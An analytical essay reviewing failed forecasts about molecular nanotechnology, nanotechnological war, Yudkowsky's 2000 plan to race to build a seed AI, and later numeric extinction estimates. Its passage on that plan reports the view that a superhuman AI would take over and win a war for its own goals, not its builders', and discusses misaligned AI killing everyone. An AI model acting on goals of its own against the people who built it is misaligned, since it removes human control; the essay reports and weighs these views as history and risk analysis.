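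Smalley's claim about water was wrong, because chemists had been running enzymes in organic solvents since the 1980s. In a 2004 letter reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions but of none who would defend the claim about water. Smalley's argument about fingers refutes only a machine that Drexler had not proposed. But Smalley had a point about the short list, because Drexler supported his answer with calculations and chemists could reasonably ask for experiments.

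The exchange settled little, and the responses to it are not evidence of whether the chemistry works. The New Atlantis (2004) wrote that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. The magazine that published the exchange printed eight letters in response. Ralph Merkle, an ally of Drexler, counted five that supported molecular manufacturing, one that clearly opposed it and two that seemed sceptical, according to Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate*.

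Some laboratory evidence already existed. In 2003 a Japanese group lifted single silicon atoms out of a silicon surface and put others back, using only the mechanical contact of a probe, at 78 degrees above absolute zero. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, calls this one of the most important experiments in the field because it showed that Drexler's kind of chemistry was possible. The list of working reactions therefore had at least one entry, though it was as short as Smalley expected.

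### Jones and the physics of small things

Richard Jones made a more careful objection. He accepted that people could build machines from single molecules, because cells are full of them. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he also said that Drexler's approach broke no physical law. But he objected that Drexler wanted to shrink ordinary engineering, with its gears and bearings, to a scale at which matter behaves differently.

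Jones used the example of a tiny submarine in the bloodstream. Three things would defeat its designers.

- Water would feel extremely thick. Engineers compare the effects of inertia and viscosity with the Reynolds number, which is more than a million for a human swimmer and about 0.0001 for a submarine 100 nanometres long moving at a millimetre a second. If its engine stopped, the submarine would coast for much less than the width of an atom.
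- Water molecules would constantly knock it about, an effect called Brownian motion, and its own parts would bend and shake.
- Surfaces attract each other strongly at this scale, so the submarine would probably stick to the first one it touched.

Cells use all three conditions. Their molecules drift until they meet, stick together in the right arrangement and work by changing shape. Jones concluded that engineers should copy these methods, and that Drexler's rigid machines were the approach "least likely to deliver results".

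Drexler's later design, a sealed factory, avoids part of this objection. A dry machine has no water to push through and no water molecules hitting it. Its parts still shake with heat, and the size of that motion depends on how stiff they are. For a part held in place with stiffness *s*, the typical displacement is

σ = √(k_B T / s),

where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. That is good enough to choose where a molecule goes. A part a hundred times softer strays by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than that distance. This is why Drexler wanted to build with diamond-like materials.

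A contributor to *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, an online discussion of Jones's argument, pointed out that probe microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision for decades, at room temperature, despite the shaking. This is a fair answer on positioning, but a microscope tip is attached to a large, rigid instrument, and its precision doesn't show that thousands of tiny parts can slide past one another without sticking or wasting energy.

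In 2005 Jones listed six practical problems that stood in the way of molecular nanotechnology, along with research that might solve them. Some twenty years later he thought researchers had made little progress on any of them. Supporters knew the problems were serious. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which wants to build Drexler's kind of factory, has kept its own list of technical challenges since 2001 and describes it as lengthy and almost certainly incomplete.

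Jones also forecast in 2004 that designing an artificial form of life better adapted to the Earth than natural life would be unrealistic for at least twenty years. That period ended in 2024, and he was right. His was an easier forecast than Kurzweil's, because most things that nobody knows how to build are not built within twenty years.

### What the National Academies concluded

In 2003 the US Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could be used to manufacture materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules drift together into a stable pattern without anything placing them. A National Research Council committee responded in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a longer review. The committee found that self-assembly could make materials and simple devices, then went beyond its instructions to consider Drexler's kind of manufacturing.

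The committee explained that self-assembly alone would not be enough because it cannot correct errors, so the chance of a flaw grows with the number of parts. If each of N parts has a chance *p* of going wrong, the chance of a perfect product is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when *p* is small. Drexler's 1992 textbook *Nanosystems* includes a design for a molecular arm with about four million atoms. If one atom in a million were misplaced, fewer than 2% of the arms would be perfect, compared with 99.6% if one in a billion were misplaced.

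To make large products, Drexler's machines would have to work very fast, make very few errors and waste almost no energy. The committee noted that he had given technical arguments for all of these, but found them hard to judge because nobody had demonstrated many of the main ideas by experiment. The tools for building such structures did not yet exist and could only be modelled on computers. Showing that a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it".

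The committee did not call the assembler impossible, but concluded that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies that people might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments to test the theory. It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rocket space travel and to studies of space elevators. The first satellite flew 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator.

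Both sides could find something to like in the report. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* called the result "quite good" and guessed that a committee member who also sat on the institute's board had played a large part in it. Two years later Treder wrote that the Center and its allies "apparently have won the argument" on feasibility. That claimed too much, because the committee had said that nobody could yet predict what such systems would achieve. This uncertainty was also a reason to distrust the Center's dates.

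### Two meanings of one word

Many of Drexler's supporters blame politics. Their account begins with the changing meaning of the word "nanotechnology". According to MIT Technology Review, the Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi coined it in 1974 for very precise machining. Drexler made it famous in 1986 as a name for building with assemblers. The US government then defined it much more broadly, to include research at the atomic, molecular or macromolecular level, at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) reprints this definition.

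This covers much ordinary chemistry and materials science. Jones's examples from 2004 include stain-resistant trousers, better sun creams and reinforced tennis rackets. Drexler began to call his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion, but Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, still warned readers about the word's "strange dual meaning".

The confusion affected where the money went. The New Atlantis argued that when American politicians discussed the industrial promise of nanotechnology, they had Drexler's vision in mind and thought they were funding it. But Rintamaki says the new national programme spent almost all its money on Smalley's kind of nanotechnology, which is chemistry at small scales. A research plan that Drexler helped produce in 2007 got no funding.

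Rintamaki thinks ridicule did more harm than the lack of money. For years, scientists dismissed the subject as pseudoscience, which gave young chemists who needed jobs good reason to work on something else. When Drexler published another book in 2013, the magazine that had printed his debate with Smalley titled its review "Delusions of Grandeur".

Jones finds the political explanation unconvincing. He argues that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is an excellent way to make a career, and that an argument among American scientists did not bind researchers abroad. He asks why China has not built an assembler if it is easy to do. Around 2008, Britain's research council gave the physicist Philip Moriarty a grant to study mechanosynthesis with probe microscopes, which led to useful research but no assembler.

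Jones's question refutes the claim that the molecular assembler was easy to build and only politics delayed it. It is less effective against the more modest claim that the assembler is hard to build and very few people have tried, because every country could neglect a difficult project that has no customers and a poor reputation.

Little work has gone into building an assembler. In 1993, seven years after Drexler's book, *Nanotech engines of hyperbole* reported that his bearings and gears existed only as designs on a screen, though sceptical chemists admitted that they would work if someone could push the particles into place. In 2015 GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* found that a few small non-profit groups worked explicitly on such manufacturing and that universities gave it little direct attention. Rintamaki found only a handful of relevant experiments in the three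 decades after *Nanosystems*. The best-known plan for making diamond structures with a small set of molecular tools appeared in 2008, and nobody had published an experiment that followed it up.

### The state of the work in 2026

Rintamaki divides the route to molecular manufacturing into five steps: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure made by mechanosynthesis, motors, assemblers, and an object large enough to see. As of 2024, researchers had completed only the first step, and they have since made progress towards the second.

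Researchers have long struggled because they rarely knew the exact arrangement of atoms at the tip of their needle, and without knowing it, they could not plan a reaction. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes a way round this. The researchers put designed molecules on a flat silicon surface and brought the needle to them, so that each molecule acted as a probe that imaged the tip. The molecules could also react with the tip, and the researchers used them to pull off hydrogen atoms repeatedly, with positions controlled to less than a tenth of a nanometre.

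Two papers report using the method to build structures. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) describes preparing reactive spots on a hydrogen-coated silicon surface, then moving carbon atoms onto them in pairs. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports that a team at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, added carbon atoms and removed silicon atoms at chosen positions. The team made several carbon and silicon structures that nobody had reported before.

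These experiments are the best answer so far to Smalley's last letter. The researchers chose the molecules and the positions, and the reactions they wanted took place on a dry surface without enzymes. The experiments do not address Jones's objection, because the structures have no moving parts. They also provide little evidence about speed. A microscope placing one atom a minute would take more than seven years to finish the four-million-atom arm from *Nanosystems*. Drexler's machines are supposed to perform a million operations a second, which would finish the arm in four seconds.

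Automation may close some of this gap. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision. This saves skilled operators time, but a large microscope still moves the molecules.

Progress with soft, wet molecules has been much faster.

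- Chemists have made molecular motors, and Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in chemistry for work on them. Rintamaki judges them far weaker than the motors in Drexler's designs.
- Nadrian Seeman founded the field of DNA nanotechnology. Researchers can now fold DNA into planned shapes, a technique called DNA origami, and use the results in sensors and experimental drug delivery. Dam (2026), in *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics*, lists the remaining obstacles, which include stability, safety in the body and the difficulty of manufacturing at scale.
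- Computers can predict the shapes of proteins and design new ones. The 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry went to David Baker for protein design and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts protein structure.
- The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 travel into cells inside tiny self-assembled particles. Jones considers these the nearest thing to medical nanorobots that anyone has made, and they work on biological principles.

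Protein design matters most for judging Drexler, because his route to the assembler began with protein machines. People have taken that first step, with help from AI, but nobody has used designed proteins to make the rigid parts that were supposed to follow. *Nanotechnology* (1995), a former believer's notebook, revised in July 2026, observes that even people Drexler inspired ended up doing work more "wet, stochastic and dirty" than his vision. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026), a sympathetic article for the book's fortieth anniversary, still calls the molecular factory a long-term goal.

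### Impossible, untried or late

Nobody has shown that an assembler is impossible. Smalley's strongest arguments were against designs that Drexler had not proposed, Jones accepts that the machines would break no law of physics, and molecules have now reacted where researchers placed them. According to *Nanotechnology's spring* in Works in Progress, Hall, whose own forecast date was 2010, still maintains that "absolutely standard physics" predicts that such machine parts will work. But an assembler could be physically possible and still be too unreliable or expensive to build.

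How strongly the missed dates suggest that an assembler is impossible depends on how hard people tried to build one. Suppose an enthusiast in 2005 was 90% sure that an assembler was possible, and 95% sure that someone would build one by 2020 if it was. After 2020 passed without one, Bayes's rule would raise the enthusiast's probability that it was impossible from 10% to 69%. If so few people were working on it that even a possible assembler had only a 10% chance of being built by 2020, the same failure would raise that probability only from 10% to 11%.

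The second calculation is closer to what happened, so the missed dates are weak evidence for Smalley's "never". But lack of effort does not excuse the forecasters, because predicting when a technology will arrive includes predicting that people will do the work. Treder had called molecular manufacturing apparently inevitable, and Phoenix had expected its immense usefulness to speed up its development. Drexler did say in his 2003 debate with Smalley that it would need a coordinated engineering effort and that uncoordinated science projects would not be enough, but this was eight years after he gave *Wired* the date of 2015.

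Even a large effort might have missed those dates. The earliest ones left only a few years to develop tools, motors and control systems that nobody had built in any form, and the experiments of 2025 and 2026 are still at the beginning of Rintamaki's list. It is therefore safest to call the assembler late, although that assumes it will eventually be built, and nobody knows whether it will.

The reason for the delay also affects what to expect next. Jones notes that many people in Silicon Valley expect artificial general intelligence to develop molecular nanotechnology quickly. This is plausible if the main obstacle was a shortage of people willing to do the work, since AI could supply the labour. But Jones argues that if Drexler drew the wrong lesson from biology, it is not clear that AI will help. A very capable AI might then choose to build softer machines instead, as most chemists have.

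## Nanotechnological war: a forecast that shaped a plan to build AI

Some people who expected assemblers around 2010 feared military use of the machines more than a laboratory accident. They argued about this on the Extropian mailing list, whose members hoped that technology would free humanity from ageing, poverty and the limits of the human brain. One of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later took Bryan Caplan's bet on the end of the world. Around the age of twenty, he was so worried about a catastrophic nanotechnological war that he set out to build a superhuman AI before one could break out. No such war has happened, but the organisation he helped to found became one of the first to work on the dangers of AI.

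### Why an armed peace might not last

The physicist Mark Gubrud made the fullest version of the argument about war in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a draft for a Foresight Institute conference. He argued that countries armed with assemblers could not keep a stable peace, even though countries armed with nuclear weapons had done so. His argument has five premises.

- Several countries would get assemblers at about the same time. Gubrud wrote that nobody was close to building one in 1997. He expected a race to start once the goal looked about five years away. Even a small lead would be very expensive, so no country was likely to get far ahead.
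- Self-copying factories would make arms races explosive. If a machine could copy itself in 15 minutes, a country might turn all its available materials into weapons in as little as a day. Each round of copying that a country missed would leave it with half its rival's forces, so a country that started an hour late would be outnumbered 16 to 1.
- Striking first would pay. Tiny weapons from both sides would mingle throughout the oceans and in orbit, very close to their targets. Even an automatic counterattack would come too late to save many of them, because no warning can travel faster than light.
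- Nuclear weapons would stop deterring attack. Machines could dig deep shelters for whole populations and build interceptors in almost any number. Saboteurs the size of insects could disable an enemy's warheads.
- Countries would have more to fight over and less to lose. Trade would shrink as each country made what it needed at home, while the oceans and space would become worth seizing.

In 2005, IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* repeated the point about trade, arguing that self-sufficient countries have less reason to stay on good terms. Gubrud concluded that "deterrence will become obsolete". He proposed a single international security system, starting with a treaty against weapons in space.

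Gubrud predicted another world war if countries kept threatening each other, but he did not predict extinction. He gave no probability and said only that assemblers might arrive within the first few decades of the century.

The premise about arms races depends heavily on how fast the machines copy themselves. If they took a month to double, a country that started an hour late would be only 0.1% behind, and diplomats would have weeks to talk. Even with 15-minute copying, the 16-to-1 advantage from an hour's head start would last only until the leader ran out of materials and the other country reached its own limit about an hour later. The leader would have to notice the gap and attack before it closed. Gubrud answered that fear of such a gap would be enough to start the race.

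He also gave a reason to doubt his premise about nuclear weapons. A country that thought its deterrent was weakening could use the new factories to build millions of warheads, or doomsday machines like the one Leo Szilard described in 1950. Gubrud thought this new balance of terror might be unstable too, but he could not show that it would be.

People on the mailing list raised the same difficulty. In March 2000 a member who called himself Zero Powers asked why mutually assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, would not work as it had in the Cold War. Yudkowsky had already answered in January 1999, when he called Gubrud's paper the only "halfway sane analysis" he had seen. He wrote that countries could develop nanotechnology with less visible warning than nuclear weapons, gain more by using it and do better by striking first. A nuclear power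 that saw a rival getting ahead might launch its missiles while it still could.

Billy Brown, another member, replied that it depended on whether computers could already design weapons without human engineers when the first assembler appeared. If they could, he expected a very short arms race and then a war that only some soldiers and leaders on the winning side would survive. If automated design arrived together with primitive assemblers, he thought governments would have time to adjust and a good chance of avoiding war. Even in his worse scenario, the survivors would have the tools to rebuild. In October 2000 one member of the list wrote that technologies able to end the world were still several decades away.

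Gubrud thought that advanced AI could cause the same crisis even if nobody built an assembler. He saw people as the limit on weapons production, because they get tired, make mistakes and refuse to be herded into senseless wars. AI that could replace people throughout a war economy would remove that limit. He called such AI "artificial general intelligence", and Red Hot Cyber's *The AGI Revolution* credits his paper with the first use of the term.

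Gubrud also thought it would be safer for assemblers to come before advanced AI, because if AI already existed, progress from the first assembler to vast arsenals would probably be too fast to control. Yudkowsky accepted much of Gubrud's analysis of war but wanted AI to come first.

### From gray goo to nanowar

In January 1999, Yudkowsky considered gray goo and a nuclear war provoked by nanotechnology the most likely ways for humanity to die. By November he had changed his mind about gray goo, telling the list that any half-sane designer could avoid it. Drexler called the scenario an obsolete distraction nearly five years later. Yudkowsky now feared "nanowar", the large-scale military use of nanotechnology. He had been reading a history of the First World War and had become convinced that countries in a real war use every weapon they have.

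Yudkowsky did not think diplomacy could prevent such a war for long. In September 1999 he wrote that if Zyvex succeeded in building assemblers, it should immediately conquer the world to stop anyone else from getting them. Another member objected to "control freaks" who wanted to take over the world to protect themselves. The following March, Yudkowsky told someone working on military policy that preventing nanowar was hopeless in the long run. He asked only for a delay of at least two years after the invention of nanocomputers, so that he could use one to run an AI.

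### The dates and their scores

Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity* to the mailing list on 1 January 2000. By the Singularity he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. Yudkowsky (2000) estimated when nanotechnology and AI would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and no superhuman intelligence appeared first. He gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, with 2012 as the midpoint. He later added that the midpoint might be 2010 or earlier. For AI he gave only one year, 2020.

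The table adds his guesses from 1999 and 2001, which had no probabilities and so get no score.

| Made in | Forecast | Result | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology no later than 2010 | Failed | None |
| 1999 | Nanowar before 2015 | Failed | None |
| 1999 and 2000 | Superhuman AI in 2020 | Failed | None |
| 2000 | 95% chance of nanotechnology in 2002–2020 | Did not arrive | 0.90 |
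| 2000 | 65% chance of nanotechnology in 2007–2015 | Did not arrive | 0.42 |
| 2000 | 50% chance of nanotechnology by 2012 | Did not arrive | 0.25 |
| By April 2001 | 50% chance of nanotechnology by 2010 or earlier | Did not arrive | 0.25 |
| 2001 | His own team's AI surpasses humans in 2005–2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Failed | None |

The nanotechnology forecasts were all scored on the same fact, that no one has built an assembler, so they count as one mistake. It was a large mistake, because Yudkowsky's 95% range left at most a 5% chance that assemblers would arrive after 2020 or never. Someone who gave that outcome an even chance would have assigned it at least ten times the probability he did. Both of his ranges roughly fit a bell curve, and if he had one in mind, he thought the chance of having no assembler by the end of 2026 was less than one in a thousand.

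Yudkowsky was more confident than the experts' disagreement at the time justified. He wrote that he had interpolated between experts' guesses and adjusted for later news, and he cited Drexler's date of 2015 from *Wired*. The five dates in the magazine's table average 2011, almost exactly the middle of his ranges, but they run from 2000 to 2025, and two fall outside the range he was 95% sure of.

He then moved the midpoint earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large new investments. He may have been thinking of the American national programme, which did little to bring assemblers closer. His condition that progress would continue at the current rate does not excuse the miss, because the forecast was partly a judgement of what that rate was.

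The predicted date for AI was also wrong, but AI is now much closer to surpassing people than anyone is to building an assembler. Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive about ten years before AI, and the order now looks reversed. That error mattered more to his plan than either wrong date, because the whole plan was a response to the expected ten-year gap.

He predicted that the future, if nobody changed its course, "ends with the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons". He thought most people would probably become casualties and saw a significant chance that everyone would die. Nobody has built the machines, so this prediction remains untested.

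### Two numbers to avoid

The 30% probability of nanowar in Yudkowsky's plan is part of an illustration of how to choose between actions. He never estimated the actual probability in the plan. In the illustration, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity, while for another action the chances are 20% and 45%. If other outcomes count as neutral, the second action is better as long as nanowar is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. Yudkowsky introduced the 30% with "for example" and wrote that he had never used the arithmetic in practice.

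The other number comes from a quotation that circulates online. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as giving a "greater than 70% chance" that molecular nanotechnology would arrive between 2003 and 2015. It credits the quotation to a 2022 post by Ben Garfinkel, but the post does not contain it. The site's version of the 2001 AI forecast also differs from the wording Garfinkel quotes. The nanotechnology forecast would fit the ranges in the plan, but that doesn't show that Yudkowsky wrote the sentence, and without the original the quotation is too poorly sourced to use.

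### Racing to build AI first

Yudkowsky treated the forecast as a deadline for building AI. He reasoned that if nanotechnology would arrive around 2010 and AI around 2020, someone had to bring AI forward by at least ten years. He set the target at 2010 and preferred 2005. He described these as the latest dates likely to be safe, not the most likely dates for AI to arrive.

He considered other routes to superhuman intelligence, including uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. But he expected uploading in 2040, too far off to be sped up enough to arrive in time. AI research mainly needed programmers and computers, so money and volunteers could speed it up more easily.

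The goal was a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next one, until it surpassed its makers. Yudkowsky did not think a single team could afford to write such a program, so he proposed creating an industry to help.

1. A few programmers would write the core of an AI and a new programming language called Flare, and give both away.
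2. Companies would use the AI to find bugs and write software more cheaply, which would give them a reason to improve it.
3. A non-profit Singularity Institute would raise money, coordinate the work and eventually run the final program on rented supercomputers.

He estimated that it would cost about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to keep two programmers working for three years. In case nanotechnology came first, he suggested designing space stations where a few people might survive the war. He also wanted to design an AI in advance that could run on the first nanocomputers and make up for its lack of intelligence with brute-force computation.

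The AI was supposed to prevent the catastrophe, but Yudkowsky did not expect it to take orders. In June 1999 he had written that if one side in a war built a superhuman AI, the AI would win the war rather than the side that built it, because it would have goals of its own. He wrote little in the plan about what those goals might be. With the world about to destroy itself, he wrote, people could not "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

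In November 1999, a list member named den Otter argued the opposite, that humanity would do better if nanotechnology came first. Den Otter put the chance that a rational AI would kill everyone at "99.something %". Yudkowsky replied by asking who is more likely to be totally wrong when two people disagree about something neither can check, the one who is 70% sure of being right or the one who is 99% sure. He added that he did not consider himself infallible.

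The forecast of nanowar was Yudkowsky's reason to hurry to build AI, so if den Otter was right about AI, the forecast itself created a danger. A false alarm about one technology can do harm by making people careless with another. This one probably did little harm, because Yudkowsky's team never came close to building a superhuman AI.

### Why he gave the plan up

Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in July 2000. Its original purpose was to build AI, and the 2001 documentation for Flare describes its mission as creating "a computer program far before its time".

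By then he had dropped much of the plan. In a note added after July 2000, he wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute did not intend to make its work open source. He had come to believe that a small private team could write a seed AI with fewer resources than he had thought. The original plan became a fallback. In 2005 he was still looking for a very small team of brilliant programmers.

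Yudkowsky gave up the goal of building AI as fast as possible because he came to believe that a superhuman AI would probably kill everyone unless its makers first solved the hard problem of giving it the right goals. This is now called the alignment problem. The failure of assemblers to appear had little to do with his decision. Garfinkel (2022) writes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that when Yudkowsky later discussed his early mistakes, he focused mainly on his failure to see how difficult and important alignment was. Garfinkel could not tell when Yudkowsky stopped expecting nanotechnology to arrive soon and kill everyone.

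### Whether the record should limit trust in him

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and that the best people could do was "die with dignity". Garfinkel, an AI policy researcher, worried that newcomers to the field were adopting this view out of respect for Yudkowsky. He argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of a percent.

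Garfinkel's clearest evidence was two failed forecasts by Yudkowsky, that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and that Yudkowsky's own team would build a superhuman AI at about the same time. Garfinkel thought the first was especially relevant because it so closely resembled the new claim about AI. In both that forecast and the new claim, Yudkowsky was far more certain than most people that a technology would soon arrive and kill everyone. Garfinkel also listed later views that he thought overconfident but not yet refuted, including Yudkowsky's expectation in 2008 that a small team with little computing power could build an AI that would suddenly transform the world.

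Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had barely turned twenty in 1999. One compared the criticism to digging up someone's high-school essays. Garfinkel replied that people that age do not usually conclude that a new technology will kill everyone within about a decade and then start an organisation to stop it.

They also pointed out that Yudkowsky had disowned his early work. On his website, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the writing of a different person with the same name. The forecast is still part of his record, but it would matter if he had learned from it. Garfinkel had found no place where Yudkowsky explained what he had learned from the failure about predicting doom.

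In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) mocks his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist" who predicted nanowar before 2015 and AI in 2020. He admits that he was wrong, but says it would be unfair to expect better because in 1999 "almost nobody is putting probability distributions on things". That excuse fits the single date for AI, but not the nanotechnology forecasts in the plan he announced on 1 January 2000. He gave those as probability ranges, and the one he was surest of was wrong. In the same plan, he wrote that people should express beliefs as "curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties".

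Garfinkel admitted from the start that he had picked his examples because they were bad, which makes them weaker evidence. Suppose a reader is unsure whether the things Yudkowsky calls 95% likely happen 95% of the time or only 60%. If one such forecast, chosen at random, turned out to be wrong, that would favour the lower figure by 8 to 1. But if a critic searched through twenty such forecasts for a failure, they would find at least one 64% of the time even if the forecaster were well calibrated, so finding one would favour the lower figure by less than 1.6 to 1.

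The nanotechnology forecast deserves more weight than an example found by such a search, because Yudkowsky had organised his working life around it. Garfinkel originally meant to show that a dramatic and overconfident prediction had guided every stage of Yudkowsky's career, but he dropped that claim because he could not be sure his examples were the most important ones.

Garfinkel later said that the examples had been the first to come to mind and that he should have explained how he chose them. He also thought he should have either defended his conclusion about deference properly or offered the post only as some evidence of how reliable Yudkowsky's estimates were. He would have added caveats to one of the technical examples or removed it. But he still believed the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

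Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, commented on Garfinkel's post, arguing that Garfinkel had judged Yudkowsky by the wrong standard. Ngo wrote that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that more cautious people have cleaner records because they make few large claims. Yudkowsky had seen the importance of AI risk long before most researchers, many of whom later moved towards his views. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but preferred to correct for this and still take his general picture of the problem very seriously.

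Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original but denied that this made his probabilities accurate. Someone who worries about a danger early, as Yudkowsky also did with nanotechnology, may have better judgement or may be willing to believe things before there is enough evidence.

The two also disagreed about how much the exact probability matters. Ngo thought that being wrong by a factor of two would rarely change a decision about which research to fund. Another commenter replied that the differences could be much larger. Preventing extinction from an engineered disease helps in only one world in 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, but in half of all worlds if that chance is 50%.

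Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to lower his stated probabilities, but it does not show by how much. Halving an estimate of 99% would still leave about a 50% chance that AI kills everyone, at least ten times Garfinkel's figure. Choosing between those numbers requires evidence about AI, which a failed forecast about assemblers cannot provide.

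## Percentages for the century: Leslie, Joy, Bostrom, Rees and the 2008 Oxford survey

Garfinkel and Yudkowsky used percentages when they argued about the end of humanity. Most earlier forecasters, including Berg's committee, Paul Ehrlich and Drexler, had attached no numbers to their warnings. But between 1996 and 2008, two philosophers, an astronomer and the participants in an Oxford conference gave numerical estimates of the danger from all causes combined.

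### Leslie and the doomsday argument

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, made one of the first of these estimates. He wrote in *The end is nigh* (1996) that humans might have "little more than a half chance" of surviving the next 500 years. He had first put the risk of extinction over that period at about 5%, after considering nuclear war, engineered diseases, damage to the ozone layer, runaway greenhouse warming and accidents in high-energy physics. He raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised in the early 1980s.

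The argument treats a person's place in human history as evidence. Leslie estimated that about one in ten of all the people ever born are alive today. Their place in history would be ordinary if humanity died out soon, but if it lasted for many more centuries or settled the galaxy, they would belong to an early group of perhaps one in 10,000 of all humans, or fewer than one in ten million. Leslie argued that people should hesitate to think themselves so exceptional, and should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that humanity will end soon.

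Bayes's rule gives the size of the increase. A 5% risk means odds of 1 to 19. If the chance of being alive now is one in ten when humanity ends soon and one in 10,000 when it does not, the odds become 1,000 to 19 and the risk 98%. Leslie raised the risk only to 40%, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by less than 13. He thought the argument is weaker if the number of people who will ever live is not yet determined, so 40% seems to reflect his judgement of how much weaker.

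Bostrom considers the argument highly controversial and thinks humanity's situation does not meet some of the conditions for using it. Without the argument, Leslie's estimate falls to 5%.

Leslie's book *The End of the World*, published a month after the article, gave a different figure. In his review *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996), the Stanford engineer Ronald Bracewell quotes Leslie as inclined to put the chance of surviving five centuries "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which makes the risk at least 30%. Bracewell complained that Leslie had discussed many dangers in detail but refused to combine their probabilities, on the grounds that the total could not exceed 100%. An actuary would multiply the chances of surviving each danger. Ten independent dangers of 5% each leave a 60% chance of surviving all ten, so the total risk is 40%, not the 50% that adding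 them would give.

Leslie listed a nanotechnology disaster among the man-made risks that people often overlook, but he thought gray goo was probably two or three centuries away. He saw ordinary computers as the main threat in the near future, because they helped to control nuclear weapons, vital information systems might collapse, and many AI researchers expected machines to overtake people within a century. A year earlier, five experts had told *Wired* to expect an assembler between 2000 and 2025, and so far Leslie's timing looks better than theirs.

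### Joy's borrowed number and Bostrom's ranking

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these fears to a much larger audience in April 2000 with his *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) called the essay a landmark. Joy warned that extremists might one day use genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to do enormous damage. He did not rank the three, but he thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. It had not happened by 2020.

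Joy gave no percentage of his own. He reported Leslie's conclusion as a risk of at least 30%, alongside Kurzweil's view that humanity had a better than even chance of surviving. But he left out Leslie's time frame of five centuries, so readers could easily think the risk was more immediate than Leslie had estimated. A 30% risk spread evenly over 500 years is about 0.07% a year, while the same risk spread over one century would be about five times as high each year.

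Two years later, Bostrom listed eleven ways in which intelligent life from Earth might suddenly die out, roughly in order of probability. The first six were deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, somebody switching off the computer simulation we may be living in, a badly programmed superintelligence, an engineered disease and accidental gray goo. He offered the order tentatively, as a basis for discussion.

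Bostrom put nanotechnology first because he thought a machine that could destroy the living world would be considerably easier to build than a defence against it. Building the machine would need no rare isotopes or large factories, so governments would find it hard to control. He also cited Gubrud's argument that an armed peace between countries with assemblers would not last.

This ranking had implications for policy. Bostrom wrote that if a country refused to regulate assemblers, others might have to use force against it before it had attacked anyone. Like Yudkowsky, he wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, because superintelligence could shorten the dangerous period before defences were ready.

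Bostrom thought it "would be misguided" to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. Nobody can score this figure, because it has no end date and covers more than extinction.

Bostrom reviewed several general arguments before giving his 25% figure. One starts from the absence of any sign of aliens, which might mean that most civilisations destroy themselves. He concluded that this argument reveals little about humanity's prospects, and that research on how people misjudge risk was ambiguous. He gave no calculation for the figure and called it a subjective opinion.

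### What Rees meant by fifty-fifty

In his 2003 book, Martin Rees put the chance that today's civilisation will last until 2100 at 50% or less, in a passage that the physicist Robert Park quotes in *End of the world?* (Issues in Science and Technology). Rees explained in an interview, *Our Fragile Future* (Vision), that he meant a 50% chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. He thought it unlikely that everyone would die.

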